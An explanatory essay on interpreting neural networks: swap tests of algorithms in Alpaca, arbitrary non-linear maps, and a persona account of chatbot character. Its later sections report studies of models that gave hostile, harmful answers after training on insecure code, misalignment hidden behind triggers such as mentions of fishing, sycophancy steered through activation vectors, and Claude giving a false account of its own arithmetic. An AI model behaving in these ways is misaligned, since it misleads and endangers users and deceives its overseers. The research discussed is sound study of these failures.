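For the lower-bound algorithm, a swap might use two runs. In the first, Alpaca has to decide whether $3 is between $4 and $8. The answer is no, because $3 is below the lower bound. In the second, Alpaca has to decide whether $9 is between $2 and $6. The answer is again no, but $9 passes the lower-bound check. If we insert the result of that check into the first run, Alpaca should answer yes, because the price now passes the lower-bound check and $3 is below the upper bound of $8.

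At each layer, Alpaca has 4,096 activations for each token, a word or a piece of one. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation of these 4,096 numbers, and also let the search decide how many of the rotated dimensions to swap. Successful searches needed only 5–10% of the dimensions for each variable. They repeated this at seven layers and at many positions in the text, and reported the best of three attempts:

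| Algorithm | Highest share of swaps that gave the predicted answer | Approximate share with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Interval | 72% | 60% |

The two algorithms with separate checks did about as well as anyone could expect for a model that gets 15% of the questions wrong. They are compatible, because a network that makes both checks must make the lower-bound check. The lower-bound algorithm's slightly higher score is therefore no reason to think that Alpaca skips the upper-bound check, and Wu and colleagues note that matching two variables at once is harder than matching one. The activations matched the checks best around layer 10 of 32, soon after Alpaca had processed the price.

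The results also held up in new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation using only the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 and then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51, where 95% of swaps succeeded. When they added irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", the score for the two checks fell only to 83%. Even on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, 71% of swaps gave the answer that the algorithm predicted.

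This is good evidence for a higher-level generalisation about Alpaca. Once we know the results of the two checks, most other facts about its activations make little difference to its answer. But the generalisation covers only bounds that are neither too close nor too far apart. To predict which questions Alpaca would get wrong, we would need to know more about the activations.

The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Wu and colleagues point out that their search could miss a variable that the network encodes in a complicated way, and that a rotation can find only variables encoded along straight directions. A more powerful search might have found a midpoint, but it might have found one even if Alpaca didn't use one.

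### If any mapping will do

A rotation is a very restricted way to match activations with variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without that restriction, when the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

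- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with all finite pieces of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The sum of 1, 2 and 3 shows roughly why. Each input has its own activations, so a complicated enough map can give each of them any label. It can label the activations for 1, 2, 3 as "partial sum 3, with 3 still to add", even if the network never adds the first two numbers. When someone changes the label to "partial sum 9, with 3 still to add", the map has to turn the new label back into activations. It can use any that lead to the answer 12, and the third condition guarantees that there are some. The network then gives the predicted answer, but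 only because whoever built the map already knew what the algorithm and the later layers would do.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from examples. So they also tried to learn some, using small reversible neural networks as the maps. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. When the maps were rotations, the best algorithms fitted the early layers well and the last layer badly, but with the more powerful reversible networks they fitted every layer almost perfectly. With these maps, the algorithms even passed more than 80% of swaps in networks whose weights were still random.

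Another test asked whether an algorithm describes how language models complete a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm finds which name is repeated and picks the other. With a powerful map, the algorithm passed 100% of swaps in untrained models of every size tested. The proof does not cover this result, which comes from experiment, because untrained models can't do the task. The map must therefore have supplied the ability to do it.

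One algorithm failed with every kind of map. In the task with pairs, it copies the first item and leaves all the comparisons to the final step, and it passed only about half of the swaps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on just 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on them, which suggests that the map was too small to fit the full set. A larger map might have succeeded, so this failure is only weak evidence against the algorithm.

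The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Let A, B and C each stand for the statement that a particular pair of items matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" are always true or false together, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the longer formula's steps and another to use the shorter formula's steps. With simple maps, the right algorithm passed almost every swap in both networks, while the wrong one passed about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With powerful maps, the wrong algorithm did as well as the right one or nearly as well.

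### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers had already met a version of this problem. In an early account from 1967, Hilary Putnam said that a physical system runs a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the two sequences match. But a rock warming in the sun also passes through a sequence of states. We could label its state at noon "1, 2, 3", its state a second later "partial sum 3", and its state a second after that "6". By this standard the rock has added three numbers, and different labels would make the same states count as a game of chess.

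An obvious reply is that the rock would not have reached 15 if we had given it 4, 5, 6. A program determines what would happen with other inputs, but the labels cover only what did happen. David Chalmers made the requirements stricter by dividing a program's state into several parts. The physical system must have corresponding parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea in their 2025 paper by defining running an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction.

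Sutter's theorem shows that the stricter requirement is not enough if we can also choose how to divide the system into parts. Unlike the labelled rock, the powerful maps pass tests about what would happen, but they do so by mixing all the units in a layer and dividing the mixture into new "parts" that suit the algorithm. The description of the network is still less arbitrary than that of the rock. Sutter and colleagues fix in advance what counts as a question and an answer, so the theorem applies only to networks that get the answers right, and only the account of the steps in between remains arbitrary.

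The choice of interpretation matters more here than it did for the chess program's moves, where Searle's objection that voltages need an interpreter hardly mattered. If two algorithms fit the network equally well, the one we choose is still supposed to let us predict how the network will behave when we change it.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only rotations, as Wu and colleagues did. This worked in the networks with a known algorithm, where simple maps were enough to identify the right one. But the restriction assumes that networks encode variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are encoded differently. In those cases, we would reject a true description because our maps were too simple to find it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using rotations where there is independent reason to think the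 assumption holds.

A second remedy is to prefer simple maps without insisting on them. Results from during training give this some support. One language model began to succeed at the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful maps had fitted it almost perfectly from the start, while the accuracy of rotations, which are simpler, rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. So a simple map seems more informative. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better fit justifies. Researchers who used probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it.

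Dennett's criterion for a real pattern suggests part of an answer, if we include the map in the length of the description. The algorithm for the task with names is very short, but if connecting it to the activations takes an eight-layer network, the full description is much less compact than it appears. This is a reason to count the map's complexity against the algorithm, but it doesn't settle how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

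The most useful remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, using one set of names to learn the map and a completely different set to test it. The powerful map now failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a rotation also did fairly well. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 in an untrained version of the model from which Alpaca was made. Their search found rotations that passed up to 69% of swaps, about as many as always giving the most common answer would, but the rotations' success rate dropped to zero in every new condition.

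This is the test of projectibility that Kim applied to jade, and a map that works for Juana and Kristi is little help in predicting how an untrained model responds to other names. But the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters. In the networks with a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm also passed swaps that Sutter and colleagues had not used to find the map, because those swaps were of the same kind as the ones they had used. An experimenter therefore has to think of a change that would separate a real regularity from a memorised one, and there is no general method for doing this.

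### Several explanations that all pass

Even without powerful maps, more than one explanation may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

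They tried both strategies that researchers commonly use. The first is to start with an algorithm and look for units that match its variables. They tested only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in more than one place. The second is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units do. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations.

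Some of these results are less worrying than they seem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different places, but a network may run the same algorithm in more than one place. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and so 16 pairs of runs, compared with a million for the sum of three digits. A larger task gives wrong algorithms more chances to fail, as the midpoint algorithm did in Alpaca. But it also allows many more algorithms, and Wu and colleagues tested only four. They claim only that a perfect score would identify a correct description of Alpaca, which might not be the only one.

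Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers should demand stricter tests until only one explanation is left, or accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. The second response is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree about the effects of every change someone might want to make. If they disagree about the effect of one change, making that change would test them further.

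### Where to look for an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks compute their answers. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against its attempts to explain networks from their smallest parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who defend the field, also see a problem with this approach. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they note that researchers have a complete lower-level description of a network and still don't understand it, which they call an example of the pitfalls of reductionism.

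Williams and colleagues reply that the field is not committed to reductionism, because a mechanism need not consist of the smallest parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, and also explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other. The price study supports this reply, because Wu and colleagues started with whole algorithms and looked for activations that matched them. Their explanation of Alpaca's answers refers to bounds and checks but not to individual units.

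The reply leaves open whether a particular network has a mechanism at a level that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they call this the principle of explanatory optimism. Alpaca's two checks are an encouraging case, but comparing a price with two bounds is a very simple task. Someone who shares Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts could accept the whole study and still expect no comparable summary of how a model writes an essay.

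Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, and that this explanation describes the structures the network learned. On their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true explanation, and one of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Depending on the tool's settings, researchers find a small number of broad features or a larger number of narrow ones. This variation, which many see as a fault in the tool, is a fault only if there is a correct number of features to find.

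The evidence fits Williams and colleagues' view somewhat better, since more than one explanation passed the swap test even in a network with six hidden units. That doesn't make all decompositions equally good. The network trained on "B and (A or C)" had units for B and for "A or C" because Sutter and colleagues had put them there. The map that fitted an untrained model could not predict the results for new names, so it also fails the pragmatic standard.

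## A chatbot's character: generalisations about what a language model will do

Someone who has used a chatbot for a week can often guess how it will respond to a new request. If it politely refused to write a phishing email, it will probably also politely refuse to forge a doctor's note. Such guesses treat the chatbot as a character, or persona, with stable traits. The weights and the text of the conversation determine the probability of every possible reply, but nobody can predict the refusal by inspecting billions of weights without running the model. A description of a model's character, if it works, covers nearly everything the model writes, whereas the two checks in Alpaca explain only how it answers one narrow kind of question.

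### A persona chosen by training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Many of these documents describe people with their own aims. Suppose that in one story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to take account of what David wants. In post-training, developers adjust the weights using dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant.

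In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful Assistant and a sarcastic one as equally likely, and that the helpful one would give a particular friendly answer 80% of the time and the sarcastic one 20%. One training example with that answer raises the probability of the helpful Assistant to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. We then predict what the finished chatbot will do by asking what the resulting character would do.

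It follows that training on one behaviour should change others, because it changes which character is the most likely source of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

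Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant can vary between conversations, since the earlier part of a conversation is further evidence about the character. They also leave open whether the persona explains everything a chatbot does. Some people think the underlying model has alien aims and only plays the Assistant. Others think the model has no aims and runs the character much as a computer's operating system runs a program. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, even if none of the personas has that aim. Marks and colleagues ask whether the chatbot would ever surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant, which is close to asking whether the description of its character is closed.

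Behaviour unlike that of any real or fictional character would count against the claim, but such behaviour is hard to identify. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and then apologised. People seldom contradict themselves like this over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that the Assistant tends to answer "no" to such questions, and failed to combine the two. They may be right, but if every oddity can count as a failed simulation, very little could refute the claim.

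A coin-tossing experiment tests the limits of the persona more directly. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin to choose the Assistant's task, with heads meaning an easy probability puzzle and tails a plan to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the model from before post-training typically gave the two about equal chances. The result of the toss was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's own. Someone who knew those preferences could have guessed the direction of the effect, but not by asking what the Assistant would say, because the user was the one speaking.

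### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known evidence for the persona claim comes from *Emergent Misalignment* by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the user had not requested and the response did not mention. They then asked it questions on other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to harm people.

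The rate depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that models trained on secure code gave no such answers, so further training on code was not enough to cause them. Betley's team also did not find the effect in models trained on flawed code that users had requested for educational purposes.

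The persona claim explains this contrast, since someone who plants flaws in other people's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes flawed code for a class on request. In the comments under *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the claim would have explained the opposite result just as well, because most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly would also have behaved like a likely character. One of the authors replied that the flaws in these examples look deliberate, and that the opposite result with the bird names could hardly have supported the claim. The reader agreed that the bird result was harder to dismiss, but pointed out that real programmers make these same mistakes every day, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

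Thousands of examples do not help distinguish a malicious programmer from one who is always careless, because either would have produced all of them. The prediction therefore depends on how common each kind of programmer is in the pre-training text and how closely the examples resemble each one's work. Unless someone estimates both before seeing the result, the persona claim does not yield a definite forecast.

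The finding itself has held up in several large models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on Betley's secure and insecure code and asked each of the eight questions 30 times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before further training | After secure code | After insecure code |
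|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it much less often in 12 models whose weights are public. They trained each model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, then had it complete 240 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs, and three more were worse in one run.

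The length of training mattered too. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the task but was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. The persona claim alone does not explain why a hostile character should appear only in large models, or only after a model has nearly mastered the task.

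### Directions for traits

If a model has a trait, its activations should differ when it displays that trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in two models, with seven and eight billion weights. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), then prompted it to suppress the trait, and recorded the activations each time. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a direction, which they called a persona vector.

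Suppose a model has only two units, and their average activations are (5, 1) with the trait and (2, 3) without it. The direction is the difference between them, (3, −2). To see how far a new response lies along it, we multiply each activation by the matching number and add the results. Activations of (4, 2) give 12 − 4 = 8, while (1, 4) give 3 − 8 = −5, so the first response is probably more sycophantic. Researchers can also make the model's answers more sycophantic by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while it is writing, or less sycophantic by subtracting one.

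Chen's team did this for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to make things up, and for four other traits in less detail. When they trained the models further on various kinds of data, the shift along each direction correlated with the change in the matching trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. But shifts along one trait's direction also correlated with changes in other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the directions do not separate the traits cleanly.

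OpenAI researchers found something similar in the GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code. The feature that most strongly controlled the hostile answers was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training text. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that the training selected an existing character rather than building a new one.

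A persona vector is a little like a bridge law for one model, since it links the word "sycophantic" to a quantity that we can calculate from activations. The link still depends on the higher-level description, because Chen's team could find the vector only by starting from a description of the trait. The link is also not an identity, since a vector can be a good way to detect and change a trait even if the trait depends on much else in the network.

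Later studies confirm that the method works but has limits. In *PERSONA* (2026), each trait's score rose steadily as the researchers added more of its vector, though scores for traits such as dependability were already near the maximum. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found the vectors informative at several stages of pre-training and after post-training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the usual method failed to find a direction for some traits, but that a vector from a related version of the model could supply one. The paper leaves open whether a map of one model's traits will fit other models.

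*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the traits themselves. It used the vectors to steer a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in strategic games, and found that what the model wrote did not always match how it played. An altruistic person both speaks and acts for the benefit of others, and we use the word partly to predict one from the other. If a model can sound altruistic and play selfishly, the word is less useful for the model than for a person.

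### Prompts, long conversations and retraining

Testing a chatbot's character on ordinary questions can give a misleading result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

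Training on insecure code left a similar trace. When the researchers mixed the code with ordinary helpful dialogues, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told the model to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. Training a model on 10,000 helpful dialogues after the insecure code did not remove the problem. After training on the flawed code written for educational purposes, GPT-4.1 did give misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned such purposes.

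Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn different personas for different contexts, which is consistent with the persona claim. But people's ordinary understanding of character is little help in predicting which contexts will trigger which persona. Nobody would expect a friendly person to turn nasty when someone mentions fishing. In other experiments, the researchers gave the model instructions during training that made the bad behaviour acceptable. Afterwards, instructions of a similar form could trigger misaligned answers even if they had the opposite meaning, whereas a character who understood the instructions should have responded to what they meant. Conditional irrelevance therefore fails for these models, because two of them could answer every standard question alike and still behave differently when fishing is mentioned, and we would have to examine their training data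 or activations to find out.

Long conversations can also change the persona. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in 275 different roles, including a librarian, a demon and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, though another model needed 19. In all three, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like the Assistant to the most fantastical ones. Lu's team then held a conversation in which the user kept asking a model to attend to its own experience. Its activations moved steadily away from the Assistant's end, and it began to describe itself as conscious. When the researchers limited this movement, the behaviour disappeared. Measuring activations can therefore show when predictions based on the Assistant are about to fail.

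Retraining changes how a model plays its characters, as well as which character appears. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. Before further training, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at either end of the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. After insecure code, the same character's answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none before. The model could still follow instructions, since it made no mistakes in 300 attempts at looking up numbers in a table. So the training had made the characters cruder and harder to predict, rather than simply replacing a kind character with an unkind one. Even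 harmless training had some of this effect.

A chatbot's character is quite a good guide to how one version of it will respond to ordinary requests. It is a worse guide in long conversations about the chatbot itself. Further training can change the character, just as changing a chess program's scoring rule can end its habit of bringing the queen out early, so we need to test the character again after training.

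### Carrying the one

A good description of a character can also be a poor description of how the model works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

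The persona claim would lead us to expect this. The Assistant resembles an educated person, and educated people explain sums by carrying the one. The model learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments reduced its errors. So we can correctly predict its explanation from the description of its character, even though the explanation is false. In Dennett's terms, the explanation answers a sub-personal question at the personal level.

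People also give false explanations of their own choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by working out a plausible reason, as an onlooker might.

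The comparison has limits. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report the steps they are attending to while they solve a problem. A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper does carry the one and can say so. A language model may come closer to this when it writes out its working, because the digits it has written can affect what it writes next. But in the addition study, the model gave its explanation only after it had produced the answer.

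But descriptions suited to people are sometimes right about a model's workings. Beckmann and Butlin discuss another result from Lindsey's team, in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" was active before the model began the new line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. So it is reasonably accurate to say that the model planned the rhyme, but wrong to say that it "carried the one" in the sum, and we could not have learned either fact from the character alone.

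### What the character belongs to

Thousands of people can talk to the same model at once, and a single conversation may pass between computers in different cities. It is therefore unclear what has the character that users describe. Beckmann and Butlin ask where a mind would be if a language model had one, and their three candidates are also possible answers to this narrower question:

- a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever computers;
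- an instance-persona, which is the part of a conversation during which the activations stay in one region, such as the Assistant's;
- a model-persona, which is the set of mechanisms in a trained model that produce one persona in any conversation where it appears.

Suppose a user coaxes a model into presenting itself as a conscious being called Aura, then deletes the account and coaxes the model into doing so again in a new conversation. If the character belongs to a virtual instance, a single virtual instance in each conversation changed its character from the Assistant's to Aura's. If it belongs to an instance-persona, Aura replaced the Assistant in each conversation, and the two Auras are different individuals. If it belongs to a model-persona, the user met the same Aura twice.

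The case for the virtual instance rests on the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and draws on when it writes later ones. Because of these results, the link between one reply and the next includes much more than the visible text. Beckmann and Butlin tested whether they help maintain a persona. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted towards Aura and left the text unchanged, but shifted the stored results for the model's own replies by about 15% along the direction that Lu's team had found. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it shows that the visible text does not completely determine the persona.

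Each candidate has a weakness. A virtual instance can change so much that no single set of traits describes it. An instance-persona begins with access to everything an earlier persona stored in the same conversation, which is odd if it is a new individual. A model-persona has no memory linking its conversations, and it could accept one claim from one user and the opposite claim from another. The model-persona view also requires the regions to have real boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for such boundaries is partial. They do not choose between the candidates.

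We may not have to choose between describing the conversation and describing the model to predict what a chatbot will do. Predicting whether it will remember a user's name requires knowing about that conversation, but the same model's behaviour with other people can be a better guide to whether it will refuse to forge a doctor's note.

Loi (2026) goes further in *This Is So Claude!*, arguing that people can recognise a character without deciding what it belongs to. Listeners who know David Gilmour's guitar playing can recognise his style in a solo they have never heard, even if someone else is playing it. Similarly, a human parody can be very like Claude, and Claude can write something unlike its usual replies if a user asks it to. Different systems can therefore show the same character, and a system can keep running after it loses its character.

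This would be a case of multiple realisation, and it raises the question that Kim asked about jade. Claude and a good imitation might share only a few favourite phrases, in which case observing one would tell us little about the other. Loi proposes a test in which researchers remove the brand name and the familiar phrases from replies to many kinds of request, then ask judges who do not know the source how typical of Claude each reply is. If the judges agreed about unfamiliar replies, and their judgements helped to predict new replies, the character would probably be a projectible pattern. It would also be real by Dennett's standard, since people could use it to win bets. If the judges no longer agreed once the phrases were removed, people had only been recognising a stereotype.

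Loi also suggests that a small region of activation space might produce the character, though the character could be real even if no such region exists. Testing this in Claude would require access to its activations, which Loi believes no public service provides. Loi does not claim either idea has been confirmed. The test with judges needs no such access, but it would have to include disagreements and requests for harmful help as well as friendly advice. Otherwise, a model could pass by imitating Claude's manner perfectly, even if it would agree to forge the doctor's note.
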